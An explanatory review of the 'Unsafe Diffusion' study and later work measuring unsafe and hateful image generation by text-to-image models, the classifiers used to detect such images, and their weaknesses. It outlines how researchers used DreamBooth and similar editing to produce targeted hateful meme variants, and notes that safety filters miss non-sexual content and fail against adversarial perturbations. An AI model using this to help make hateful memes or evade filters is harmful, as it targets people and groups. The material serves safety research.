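# Unsafe Diffusion: measuring unsafe and hateful image generation by text-to-image models

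## What counted as an unsafe image, and how did the researchers detect one?

*Unsafe Diffusion*, by Yiting Qu, Xinyue Shen and colleagues, studies the harmful pictures that text-to-image models can produce. These models turn a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Qu works at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute. She and her five co-authors presented the paper in November 2023 at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security, one of the main meetings in the field.

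The researchers studied how to detect unsafe images and how often openly available text-to-image models produce them when a user is trying to get them. They also studied whether someone could use Stable Diffusion, the most popular of those models, to make new variants of hateful memes aimed at a chosen person or group. Their best-known result is that 14.56% of the images from four models were unsafe. That figure depends on their definition of "unsafe" and on the program that applied it to 17,208 images.

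### How the models work, and what was known in 2022

Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released to the public in August 2022, is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step. At each step a neural network estimates how much of the current state is noise, and the program subtracts a little of that estimate. The prompt steers the process. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, set out the rule. The network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program amplifies the difference:

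ε̃ = ε(z) + s · (ε(z, c) − ε(z))

Here z is the current noisy state, c is the prompt in numerical form, ε is the network's noise estimate, and s sets how strongly the prompt affects the image. If s is 0, the prompt has no effect. After the last step, a decoder turns the result into a picture. Nothing in this procedure checks what the picture shows, so any check has to come before or after it.

The numerical form of the prompt comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image or a text into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The embeddings of an image and a fitting caption point in similar directions, and the cosine of the angle between them measures their similarity. A program can therefore compare an image with a word, which makes CLIP useful for detection as well as generation.

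Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter compares each finished image with 17 stored concepts and blanks the image if it comes too close to any of them. The developers published the concepts only as embeddings, without the words. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, recovered the words and found that all 17 concerned sexual content, so the filter did not check for violence or gore.

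Schramowski and colleagues had meanwhile measured how often Stable Diffusion produces objectionable images. They took 4,703 prompts from Lexica, a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, and sorted them into seven categories, including hate and illegal activity. They generated ten images per prompt and ran two detectors: NudeNet, which looks for nudity, and Q16, a CLIP-based program that looks for morally objectionable content more broadly. At least one detector flagged 39% of the images. They warned that Q16 also flags some unobjectionable images, and estimated the pair's false alarm rate at roughly 9%.

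This covered one model and one collection of prompts, and Q16 gives only a yes or no, not the type of problem. Qu and colleagues wanted to compare several models across several sets of prompts and identify the kinds of unsafe images each model produced.

### Five categories of unsafe image

There was no agreed definition of an unsafe image. Schramowski and colleagues had borrowed a broad one, covering images that "might be offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety", and had themselves noted how subjective it is. Qu's team instead generated thousands of images, grouped them, and looked at which kinds of unsafe content turned up, as Qu explained to Koltermann (2023) in *AI image generators as drivers of unsafe images?*, an article from her institute.

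The researchers first collected 4,047 prompts. Of these, 2,470 were sentences from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racist and other toxic posts. They kept only sentences with the grammar of an image caption and a high score from Google's toxicity detector. The other 1,577 prompts came from Lexica, which they searched with 34 keywords from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E. Stable Diffusion, with its filter removed, produced three images per prompt, 12,141 in all. Q16 flagged 4,840 of them, about 40%.

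Next the authors computed a CLIP embedding for every flagged image and grouped the embeddings with K-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a fixed number of clusters. They tried between 2 and 50 clusters, and 16 fitted best. They then took the ten images closest to the centre of each cluster. Two authors independently described these 160 images, agreed on a codebook and then coded all of them again. Their agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

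| Theme | What the coders saw | Images (of 160) | Clusters (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | Nudity, sexual acts | 36 | 3 |
| Disturbing | Distorted faces, rotten flesh, deformed bodies | 26 | 2 |
| Political | Politicians, street protests | 15 | 2 |
| Hateful | Racial stereotypes, Holocaust scenes | 13 | 2 |
| Violent | Blood, fighting | 8 | 2 |
| Safe | Unreadable text, comics, ruins and garbage | 68 | 5 |

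*An image could carry more than one code, so the counts add up to more than 160.*

Five of the 16 clusters were safe, although Q16 had flagged every image in them. Most of the safe images showed garbled lettering at worst. The 68 images don't give an error rate for Q16, because the researchers took ten from each cluster regardless of its size, but the result supports the warning from Schramowski and colleagues.

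The approach is only partly data-driven. OpenAI's policy supplied the search terms for the Lexica prompts, and the researchers then worded their category descriptions to match that policy and the documentation of Hive, a commercial moderation service. Q16 also filtered the images beforehand, so a kind of image it doesn't flag could not become a category. The researchers acknowledge that their list is incomplete and give self-harm as an example of what is missing. Schramowski and colleagues had categories for self-harm, harassment and illegal activity.

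The "political" category fits least well with the others, since few people would call a picture of a street protest unsafe in the way a picture of a mutilated body is. The category follows the rules on OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page at the time, which barred users from generating "violent, adult, or political content". Qu and colleagues accordingly counted images "associated with political ideas, politicians, and movements", a definition broad enough to include a plain portrait of a senator. OpenAI's rule is weak evidence that such pictures do harm, because a company may have other good reasons to ban them, such as keeping its product out of elections.

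OpenAI has since narrowed its rule. As of September 2026, its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbid producing campaign messages at scale but allow a good deal of other political work, such as help with a speech that a person will deliver. Readers who find the older rule too broad have reason to look at the study's results for each category and treat the combined unsafe rate with some care.

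### Building the classifier

The researchers detected unsafe images with a program they called a multi-headed classifier, because it has a separate yes-or-no detector, or head, for each of the five categories.

The researchers began with 800 generated images, 200 from each of the four prompt sets in their main measurement. One set came from 4chan and another from Lexica. For the third, the researchers wrote 30 prompts from a template. The fourth consisted of captions of everyday scenes from MS COCO, a standard image collection. Three of the researchers labelled every image independently, and the majority decided its label. They labelled the images themselves to spare outside workers the exposure, and because an untrained person may not recognise a hate symbol.

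Agreement among the three annotators was 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement and well below the 0.74 of the earlier coding. Some of this drop was to be expected, since the 160 earlier images were the most typical of their clusters, while the 800 were drawn at random and included many borderline cases. The disagreement still limits what any classifier could achieve here, because there is no firm right answer for a program to learn when the people who wrote the definition disagree about an image.

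The vote left 580 safe images and 220 unsafe ones. Among the unsafe images, 68 were disturbing, 50 political, 48 sexually explicit, 45 violent and 35 hateful, with some images in more than one category. The researchers used 60% of the 800 images for training and 40% for testing.

CLIP's image encoder converts each picture into an embedding. The researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained five small two-layer networks on its embeddings, one for each unsafe category. Each network classifies pictures for its own category, such as sexually explicit or not. A picture counts as unsafe if at least one network flags it. CLIP already represents most of what is in a picture, so the small networks have comparatively little left to learn, which is why 480 training images could be enough.

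There may have been too few hateful images to train the detector well. The dataset had 35, so a 60% training split leaves about 21 for training and 14 for testing. Hateful imagery ranges from racial caricature to Nazi flags, and 21 examples can't cover much of that range.

### The test scores

The researchers compared their classifier with the built-in safety filter, the original Q16, and a version of Q16 that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on their own labelled images. None of these three sorts unsafe images into categories, so the comparison covers only whether an image is safe or unsafe. Precision is the share of flagged images that are unsafe, recall is the share of unsafe images that the program flags, and the F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

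| Detector | F1 score | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-headed classifier | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Fine-tuned Q16 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Q16 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Built-in safety filter | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The multi-headed classifier scores highest on three of the four measures. On recall, it scores 0.78 and fine-tuned Q16 scores 0.83, so a moderator most worried about missing unsafe images might prefer fine-tuned Q16.

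The new classifier's wide lead over the built-in filter and the unmodified Q16 should be discounted somewhat, because neither was built for the definition of unsafe used in the test. The built-in filter looks for sexual content, but the test counted a picture of a politician as a miss if the filter let it through. Q16's standard for objectionable content came from a different set of images. Fine-tuning Q16 on a few hundred of the researchers' labels raised its F1 score from 0.59 to 0.80, nearly level with the new classifier. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on the right definition, and rather little from having five heads. The heads do add the name of the category, which the researchers needed to compare models.

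Accuracy is the least informative column because 580 of the 800 images were safe, so a program that labeled every image safe would be right about 72% of the time. Q16's accuracy is below that, and the built-in filter's is barely above it.

The test set held about 320 images, of which about 88 were unsafe and 232 safe if the split kept the proportions of the full dataset. A recall of 0.78 means that the multi-headed classifier caught about 69 of the 88 unsafe images. A precision of 0.87 means that 87% of the images it flagged were unsafe, so it also flagged about 10 safe images, a false positive rate of about 4.4%. By the same arithmetic, fine-tuned Q16 caught about 73 unsafe images and raised about 22 false alarms. The difference in recall is therefore about four images, which could easily be due to chance. The 4.4% is also uncertain because it rests on so few false alarms, and its 95% confidence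 interval runs from about 2% to 8%.

The effect of a 4.4% false-alarm rate depends on how common unsafe images are. If 10 of 1,000 images were unsafe, the classifier would find about 8 of them and wrongly flag about 44 of the other 990, so the measured rate would be about 5% when the true rate is 1%. When unsafe images are common, the classifier underestimates the rate because it misses more unsafe images than it wrongly flags safe ones. The two errors cancel out when about 17% of the images are unsafe. These estimates assume that all safe images are equally likely to be wrongly flagged, which probably isn't true. A surfboard on a beach should trigger fewer false alarms than a gloomy portrait with a smear of red paint.

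Another reason to think the test was fairly easy is that images from the same prompt may have appeared in both the training and test sets, and training on one would make the others easier to classify. The 200 labelled images from the template set came from only 30 prompts, and Qu and colleagues describe no step to keep images from the same prompt together when splitting the data.

### UnsafeBench: the same classifier on other images

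Most of the same team later gave the classifier a much harder test in *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), using about 10,000 images in 11 categories from OpenAI's policy. Roughly half were real-world images from LAION-5B, a huge collection of pictures from the web, and the rest were AI-generated images from Lexica. Three authors again labelled the images, with an agreement of 0.47.

The safe images in this benchmark are difficult to classify because the researchers found their images by searching for unsafe keywords. A safe image in the hate category, for example, is one that came up in a search for hateful material and that annotators then judged safe. By contrast, many of the safe images in the 2023 test came from harmless captions.

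The multi-headed classifier covers five of the 11 categories, treating "shocking" and "disturbing" as equivalent. The table below gives its F1 scores. The last column, calculated from the benchmark's image counts, shows the score a program would get by flagging every image.

| Category | Overall | AI-generated | Real-world | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.757 | 0.815 | 0.692 | 0.79 |
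| Shocking | 0.749 | 0.780 | 0.644 | 0.68 |
| Political | 0.600 | 0.744 | 0.209 | 0.74 |
| Violence | 0.426 | 0.533 | 0.247 | 0.59 |
| Hate | 0.292 | 0.225 | 0.320 | 0.28 |

The last column shows a filter that blocks everything, only as a baseline. It is needed because F1 scores rise with the share of unsafe images, which was about 65% in the sexual set but only 16% in the hate set. Compared with that baseline, the 0.757 for sexual content is less impressive than it looks, and the 0.292 for hate is hardly better than blocking everything.

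The score drops most for political content in real photographs, to 0.209. The benchmark had 171 such photographs that the annotators judged unsafe and 242 that they judged safe, so the classifier must have missed at least seven in ten of the unsafe ones to score that low. Qu and colleagues attribute the drops to the training data, which consisted entirely of generated images. That explanation fits four of the five categories. For hate, the classifier scored higher on real photographs than on generated images, though the benchmark contained only 44 generated hateful images.

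This is partly reassuring for the 2023 study, because the researchers used the classifier mainly on generated pictures much like its training images. It is less reassuring where they ran it on photographs from the web to estimate how much unsafe material the models had trained on. The weakness on hate also appears in the original paper, where the classifier flagged only 44% of the successful hateful memes.

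UnsafeBench also tested each detector on images altered to mislead it, with changes too small for a person to notice. Under one standard method, the multi-headed classifier classified correctly only about 0.1% of the images it had previously got right. The other CLIP-based detectors did no better. This weakness is a serious problem for a filter that people want to get past, but it hardly affects counts of a model's unsafe output, where nobody is tampering with the images.

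The best detector overall was GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model that could take images as input, with an F1 score of 0.709 across all 11 categories. On hate it scored only 0.423, below the 0.533 of Q16, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4V missed about 14% of the hateful images but wrongly flagged 43% of the safe ones, while Q16 missed 31% and wrongly flagged 17%. Newer detectors have since replaced both, but no reliable tool for detecting hateful images was available when *Unsafe Diffusion* appeared, so the study's hate figures are its least trustworthy.

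## How often did the models produce unsafe images?

Qu and colleagues reported that an average of 14.56% of images were unsafe across four text-to-image models and four sets of prompts. The rate for a single model on a single prompt set ranged from 0.27% to 76.67%, so the average depends heavily on the mix of prompts.

### The four models

The researchers wanted popular models that anyone could download and run. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on 600 million captioned web images that a program had scored as attractive. Latent Diffusion has a similar design but was trained on a different set of web images and processes prompts with the language model BERT instead of CLIP.

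The third model, labeled "DALL·E 2" in the results, is an open-source replica that the researchers used because OpenAI had not released the original. They introduce it as "DALL·E 2-demo" and then shorten the name. Koltermann lists "DALL·E 2" among the best-known image generators without mentioning the replica, and a reader could easily mistake the replica's 7.16% for the figure for OpenAI's model. DALL·E mini, the fourth model, is also an open substitute for an OpenAI model that the researchers couldn't get. Unlike the other three, it is not a diffusion model.

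*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2023 classifier to images from OpenAI's real DALL·E 2 and found unsafe rates of 0.1% on the 4chan prompts and 4.3% on the template prompts, compared with 7.67% and 26.67% for the replica. OpenAI's service refuses many such requests before generating an image, so its low rates include the effect of these safeguards and are weak evidence about the underlying model.

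### The four prompt sets

The 4chan set began with the 2,470 toxic sentences from the preliminary study. Some of these had produced poor or unnatural images, so the researchers scored how well each sentence matched the images Stable Diffusion had made from it and kept the 500 with the highest scores. They calculated the scores with BLIP, an image-captioning model that can compare images and text much as CLIP does. They didn't use CLIP because Stable Diffusion relies on it.

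For the Lexica set, the researchers searched the gallery again with 66 new keywords, between 11 and 17 for each unsafe category. Most of the keywords came from earlier research, Hive's documentation and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against hate. Removing duplicates left 404 prompts, all written by Stable Diffusion users.

The template set is the only artificial one. The researchers took a sentence pattern popular on Lexica and filled its one gap with 30 phrases that explicitly name unsafe content. The last set is a baseline of 500 harmless captions chosen at random from MS COCO.

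Qu's team classed all the 4chan prompts as toxic, but only 1% of the Lexica prompts and 3% of the template prompts. The Lexica and template prompts still produced more unsafe images than the 4chan prompts.

### The results

Each model made three images per prompt. The table gives the share that the classifier flagged.

| Prompt set | Images | Stable Diffusion | Latent Diffusion | DALL·E 2 replica | DALL·E mini | All four |
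|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan | 6,000 | 18.13% | 22.00% | 7.67% | 15.53% | 15.83% |
| Lexica | 4,848 | 39.27% | 24.75% | 13.61% | 33.25% | 27.72% |
| Template | 360 | 68.89% | 30.00% | 26.67% | 76.67% | 50.56% |
| MS COCO | 6,000 | 0.27% | 0.73% | 0.27% | 0.73% | 0.50% |
| All prompts | 17,208 | 18.92% | 15.53% | 7.16% | 16.64% | 14.56% |
| All except MS COCO | 11,208 | 28.9% | 23.4% | 10.8% | 25.2% | 22.1% |

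*The last row follows from the counts and rates above it.*

The classifier flagged about 30 of the 6,000 images (0.5%) made from harmless captions. The researchers checked these and found that some were in fact unsafe. For example, Stable Diffusion produced a sexually explicit picture from a caption about a teddy bear asleep on a woman's chest. The 0.5% rate is far below the false-alarm rate of about 4.4% in the classifier's own test, which suggests that false alarms are rare on pictures of ordinary scenes.

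The models also differed in the kind of unsafe image they produced. These rates cover all four prompt sets:

| Category | Stable Diffusion | Latent Diffusion | DALL·E 2 replica | DALL·E mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 4.65% | 5.85% | 2.16% | 0.63% |
| Disturbing | 5.62% | 4.79% | 3.51% | 8.06% |
| Political | 5.83% | 3.21% | 1.42% | 5.04% |
| Violent | 2.90% | 1.05% | 0.16% | 1.00% |
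| Hateful | 1.79% | 0.98% | 0.09% | 2.72% |

DALL·E mini rarely produced sexual images, but it had the highest rates of disturbing and hateful images among the models. Poor drawing could partly explain its high rate of disturbing images, since that category includes distorted faces. But its low rate on harmless captions is evidence against this explanation, because many of those captions describe people.

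Political images were Stable Diffusion's largest category of unsafe images, but some readers may not consider a picture of a politician unsafe. Excluding images that were only political lowers the overall unsafe rate from 14.56% to about 11%, though the exact figure depends on how many images fell into more than one category. Stable Diffusion still has the highest rate, between 13% and 15%, but Latent Diffusion and DALL·E mini are close behind at about 12%.

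### What the 14.56% measures

The average weights each prompt set by its size, but those sizes don't reflect how people use image generators. MS COCO captions account for 35% of the images and template prompts for 2%. The same models and classifier would have produced a different average if the prompt sets had been different sizes.

Qu and colleagues wanted to measure a "worst-case scenario", in which someone is trying to get unsafe images, so the harmless captions don't belong in the measure. Without them, about 22% of the images from all four models were unsafe, and about 29% of those from Stable Diffusion. A determined user could get a higher rate by using only the most effective kind of prompt, the templates, which produced unsafe images half the time. The user could also keep generating until one image came out as intended, so a modest rate per image offers little protection.

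For ordinary users the figure is much too high. If h is the share of images that come from harmful prompts like those in the study, then

unsafe rate = h × 22.1% + (1 − h) × 0.5%

In the study, h was 65%. If it were 1%, the unsafe rate would be about 0.7%. The researchers did not try to measure h among real users, so their results don't give an everyday rate. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) found a similarly low rate for harmless use in *No Safe Dose*. They trained their own image generators, used a different classifier, and got about 1% unsafe images from 1,000 safe prompts, which they attribute to classifier noise.

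In the press coverage, Koltermann names only 4chan and Lexica as sources of the prompts, which gives the mistaken impression that 14.56% is the rate for harmful prompts.

### Was Stable Diffusion the most unsafe?

Stable Diffusion had the highest rate of unsafe images only on the Lexica prompts. Latent Diffusion had a higher rate on the 4chan prompts, and so did DALL·E mini on the template prompts, though DALL·E mini produced only 69 unsafe images to Stable Diffusion's 62, a difference that could be chance. Qu's team still concluded that Stable Diffusion was the model most prone to unsafe images, and chose it for their work on hateful memes partly for that reason.

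The Lexica prompts raise Stable Diffusion's rate of unsafe images relative to the other models because Stable Diffusion users wrote them. Some of those users had probably reworded their prompts until Stable Diffusion drew what they wanted, and the same wording may not work as well in other models. Without the Lexica prompts, the rates on harmful prompts are 22.5% for Latent Diffusion, 21.0% for Stable Diffusion and 19.0% for DALL·E mini. If all three harmful sets are instead weighted equally, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E mini both have rates of about 42%.

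The 4chan set is biased in the same direction because the researchers kept the sentences that Stable Diffusion had depicted best, yet Latent Diffusion still produced more unsafe images from them than Stable Diffusion did. The table supports a weaker conclusion, that the DALL·E 2 replica had the lowest rate on every harmful set and the order of the other three depends on the prompts. Stable Diffusion may still have been the most worrying of the four in practice because it was the most widely used.

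Koltermann infers from the number of unsafe images that existing filters "do not do their job adequately", but this follows only if Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter was running when the images were generated. Qu and colleagues removed the filter for their preliminary 12,141 images and do not state whether they also removed it for the main measurement. Their published code doesn't settle the question, because it includes programs for training and testing the classifier but none for generating the images. The code uses the filter only as a detector to compare with the classifier. In that comparison the filter caught 52% of the unsafe images, which is better evidence against it than the number of unsafe images generated.

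### Better understanding, more unsafe images

Differences in training data did not account for the models' different unsafe rates, so Qu and colleagues proposed that models better at capturing the meaning of a harmful prompt are more likely to generate what it describes. They tested this by computing the BLIP similarity between the harmful prompts and each model's images. The similarity was 0.40 for Stable Diffusion and Latent Diffusion, 0.37 for DALL·E mini and 0.31 for the DALL·E 2 replica.

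The replica's low similarity score fits its low unsafe rate, but similarity explains the differences among the other three models less well. Stable Diffusion and Latent Diffusion have the same similarity score, yet their unsafe rates on harmful prompts differ by more than five percentage points. DALL·E mini has a lower similarity score than Latent Diffusion but a slightly higher unsafe rate. The researchers also picked the 4chan prompts, which make up more than half of the harmful ones, for their high BLIP similarity to Stable Diffusion's images, which raises that model's score. Four models are too few to establish a relationship.

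Leng and colleagues tested the idea more directly in March 2026. They compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five multimodal large language models, which are language models that can also produce images: Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. They reused all the harmful prompts from 2023, added 220 from Schramowski's collection, and rewrote the 30 template prompts as longer, more detailed sentences. They disabled the models' external safeguards and generated ten images per prompt, 82,880 in all. They then used OpenAI's moderation service to judge each image.

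On the longer template prompts, the average share of unsafe images was 28% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20% for its faster Turbo version. The multimodal models ranged from 30% for TokenFlow to 61.3% for Janus Pro.

Part of the gap arose because Stable Diffusion often failed to draw anything recognisable. Leng's team checked the images from 50 of the 4chan prompts with complex wording for damage, such as meaningless pixels or a picture of garbled text. They found damage in 80% of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 66% of those from Turbo, but in no more than 4.5% from any multimodal model. The moderation service labelled 99.4% of the damaged images safe, so Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's rate of unsafe images on these prompts could hardly have exceeded 20%, even if every undamaged image had been unsafe.

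When the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, the damage rates barely changed (75.5% and 66.5%), so a hidden safeguard reacting to those words did not cause the damage. A test in Chinese gave similar results. Both versions of Stable Diffusion scored zero on translations of the longer template prompts because they couldn't follow the language, while Janus scored 18.3% and VILA-U 24.3%. Leng's team also considered whether the multimodal models might make a prompt more toxic as they process it. They asked three of these models to rephrase the prompts, and the new versions were less toxic.

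This is good evidence that a model can look safe because it fails to follow the prompt, but weaker evidence that multimodal models as a class are less safe than diffusion models. Leng's team separately tested FLUX.1-schnell, a diffusion model, on the original template prompts. The 2023 classifier flagged 49% of its images as unsafe, compared with 39% for Janus and 39.7% for TokenFlow.

### Have newer models become less safe?

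Leng and colleagues also ran the 2023 classifier on their main set of images, so their results can be compared with the original ones for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Model | 4chan | Lexica | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2023 study) | 18.1% | 39.3% | 68.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.2% | 18.7% | 41.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 7.6% | 21.6% | 43.0% |
| Bagel | 10.6% | 30.2% | 62.0% |
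| Janus | 10.7% | 20.0% | 39.0% |
| Janus Pro | 14.1% | 31.4% | 70.0% |
| TokenFlow | 8.0% | 22.0% | 39.7% |
| VILA-U | 38.7% | 34.5% | 60.7% |

On these prompts, the newer models are mostly no worse than the 2022 Stable Diffusion. VILA-U produced unsafe images at a clearly higher rate on the 4chan set, Janus Pro matched the older model on the template set, and none of the newer models reached its rate on the Lexica set. The comparison is rough because the classifier agreed with human judges on only 73.5% of a sample of the newer images, and because the 4chan and Lexica prompts suit the old Stable Diffusion unusually well.

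In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) ran the 934 harmful prompts from the 2023 study and 400 others on three versions of Stable Diffusion, generating ten images per prompt. The average unsafe rate fell from 20.9% for version 1.5 to 14.4% for version 2.1 and 11.3% for the XL version of July 2023.

Their detector was Stable Diffusion's own safety filter, which looks for sexual content, and most of the improvement was in that category. When two of the researchers checked the template images by eye, they saw no real change in the other four categories. A smaller comparison of 2,250 images also suggests this. From version 1.5 to XL, the unsafe rate fell by 63% when measured by the filter, but by only 38% when measured by the 2023 classifier, which covers all five categories. Neither detector was very accurate on these images. The filter agreed with the human labels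 on 80% of them and the classifier on 74%, while labeling every image safe would have agreed on 85%.

The trend is upward over a longer period and across more developers. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026 on their own collection of prompts, nine in ten of them adversarial. The share of unsafe images rose by about six percentage points per year. There were plenty of exceptions, since the rank correlation between release date and unsafe rate was 0.58, where 1 would mean that every model was less safe than all those before it. Hateful and self-harm images increased most steeply, while nudity stayed flat.

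The flat line for nudity fits what Wu and colleagues saw in Stable Diffusion. Developers seem to have worked on sexual content and left most other categories alone, and Friedrich's team interpret it the same way. But they caution that the overall rise need not mean developers have become more careless, because a more capable model draws a more realistic and recognisable version of whatever the prompt describes, which is enough to raise the measured rate. Developers' policies also differ in scope, so a company that blocks only illegal material can meet its own standard and still score badly on a broader list of harms.

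## Could the models be used to make hateful memes?

Hateful images were the rarest kind of unsafe image Stable Diffusion produced in the main measurement, which covered only images generated from written prompts. But someone who wants to attack a particular person or group can also give the model a picture to work from. Qu and colleagues tested how well this works with hateful memes.

### Why memes?

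Memes are pictures that people copy, alter and pass on, and hateful ones can spread far beyond the communities where they started. In *On the Origins of Memes by Means of Fringe Web Communities*, Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2018) traced memes through 160 million images posted on Twitter, Reddit, Gab and 4chan's politics board over 13 months. Racist memes were extremely common in the fringe communities, and the 4chan board influenced the other sites substantially because it produced so many memes. A popular variant of a meme can also become a meme in its own right and absorb imagery from others.

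People adapt hateful memes to new targets. In *On the Evolution of (Hateful) Memes by Means of Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2022), Qu, He and colleagues found about 3,300 variants of the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature of a Jewish man, among images from 4chan. Some referred to a specific country, person or organisation. Such a variant might keep the caricature's face and posture and add a flag or a politician's hair.

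People usually made these variants by hand in programs like Photoshop, which takes time and skill. Qu's team suspected that text-to-image models would reduce the need for both.

### Asking for a meme by name

The simplest way to try to make a hateful meme is to type its name. The researchers prompted each of the four models with the names of the 20 most popular memes on 4chan's politics board in Zannettou's data, generating three images per name. Two of the researchers compared the 240 images with the real memes. Stable Diffusion, Latent Diffusion and the DALL·E 2 replica reproduced none of the 20. DALL·E mini reproduced four, including Pepe the Frog, one of the two hateful memes on the list.

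Three images per name is a small sample, since a model that drew a certain meme correctly one time in ten would still fail all three attempts 73% of the time. But Stable Diffusion failed on all 60 of its images, so names alone were clearly unreliable prompts, and the researchers turned to image editing.

### Three ways to edit a picture

For this experiment, Unsafe Diffusion assumes an attacker with full access to the model, including the ability to change its parameters. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access. The attacker wants a new picture that keeps the meme's typical features, so that viewers still recognise the original insult, and clearly shows the target.

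The researchers tried three editing methods, all of which have ordinary uses, such as showing your own dog in a new setting. *DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) retrains the entire model on a few pictures of a subject until the model connects a new label with it. When the subject is a dog, training on so few pictures can distort how the model draws other dogs, so the method also trains on pictures of ordinary dogs that the model made before the retraining.

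Textual Inversion, the method in *An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022), leaves the model unchanged and searches for an embedding for one new "word" that leads the model to draw the subject. Ruiz and colleagues argue that this limits the method to what the original model can express.

SDEdit (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) needs no training. It adds noise to an existing picture, and a diffusion model then removes the noise. The more noise it adds, the more of the picture the model redraws. In Stable Diffusion's version, a prompt guides the redrawing.

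### How often it worked

Qu and colleagues applied the three methods to the Happy Merchant and Pepe the Frog. As a benchmark, they used 150 real variants from the earlier meme study, 73 of the Happy Merchant and 77 of Pepe, each with a known target. They wrote one prompt to match each variant. For each prompt, they generated eight images of each meme, for a total of 2,400 images per method.

Two of the researchers judged a random sample of 300 images, 50 for each combination of meme and method. They counted an image as successful if it kept the meme's features and clearly showed the target. They agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85.

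The researchers also computed the CLIP similarity of each image in the full set to pictures of the original meme and to the prompt.

| Method | Happy Merchant | Pepe the Frog | Success rate | Similarity to meme | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 15 of 50 | 9 of 50 | 24% | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| SDEdit | 7 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 10% | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Textual Inversion | 5 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 9% | 0.71 | 0.16 |
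| Real variants | – | – | – | 0.79 | 0.22 |

*The counts follow from the published percentages.*

DreamBooth succeeded in 24 of 100 images, so its true success rate could plausibly be between 17% and 33%. Its lead over the other two methods is too large to attribute to chance, but SDEdit and Textual Inversion differ by only one image. Across the three methods, 43 of 300 images succeeded.

SDEdit's scores show a trade-off between resembling the original meme and depicting the attacker's target. Its images resembled the meme almost as much as the real variants did, but only one in ten succeeded, because most barely showed the target. An unaltered copy of the meme would score very well on resemblance but fail completely as an attack on someone new. For both SDEdit and DreamBooth, the images closest to the meme tended to match the prompt less well. Gal and colleagues had found the same trade-off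 with harmless subjects.

The success rate also depends on what counts as hateful. The judges checked whether an image showed the meme and the target. That is enough for the Happy Merchant, because the caricature is antisemitic whatever is added to it. The Anti-Defamation League lists racist and antisemitic Pepe images in its database of hate symbols, but warns that many uses of the frog are neither and that context matters. A frog in front of a British flag would pass the judges' test without obviously attacking anybody. The 30% for the Happy Merchant is therefore the better estimate of how often DreamBooth produced a hateful meme, though with 50 images the uncertainty range is about 19% to 44%.

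### Were the results "comparable" to real memes?

Qu and colleagues describe the generated variants as comparable to those collected from the web, but the similarity scores only weakly support this. Ruiz and colleagues warn that CLIP's image similarity isn't built to distinguish between two subjects that fit the same description, such as two different yellow clocks. Gal and colleagues got scores on a par with those of real images in their own tests, but advised readers to take them "with a grain of salt" because CLIP is not very sensitive to shape.

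The generated images scored 0.04 to 0.06 lower than the real ones on similarity to the prompt. Even a gap this small can be noticeable. In Ruiz's experiments, two methods differed by 0.05, and users judged the better one more faithful to the prompt 81% of the time and the other 12%. The comparison here is somewhat unfair to the generated images, however, because the researchers based each prompt on a real variant, which was therefore bound to match it well.

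The human judgments are more informative. People had already identified all 150 real variants as variants with a recognisable target, whereas three in four DreamBooth images failed that test. The typical generated image isn't comparable to a real meme. The example pictures in the paper do look much like real memes, but the researchers picked them by hand for how well they showed the target.

### Does a low success rate matter?

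Qu's team reply, reasonably, that an attacker doesn't need the typical image. Retraining Stable Diffusion took them about 15 minutes on a powerful machine, and the retrained model can then produce as many pictures as an attacker is willing to look through. Choosing the best of a batch is normal even in research. Gal and colleagues usually made 16 candidates for each picture in their paper and showed the best.

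At a success rate of 24%, a batch of eight images has an 89% chance of containing at least one success. At 10%, the chance is still 57%. These figures assume that every target is equally easy to depict, which is unlikely. For some targets, the attacker may get nothing usable even from a much larger batch. The researchers made eight images for every prompt and meme, so they could have counted the batches that contained a success. That would have measured the threat better than the share of single images that succeeded.

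They also didn't time a person making the same memes by hand, so the saving in effort is plausible but unmeasured. They cite the picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, which went viral in March 2023, as evidence that generated memes can spread. It shows that an AI-generated image can reach a huge audience, but it was not a hateful meme.

Better prompts might raise the success rate. In a small trial, the researchers had ChatGPT reword one prompt in 30 ways and found that the resulting images matched the target better, as measured by CLIP. The trial covered only one target, the company Facebook, and the researchers didn't count successes by hand, so it is weak evidence that rewording prompts would raise the success rate for other targets.

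### What happened in October 2023

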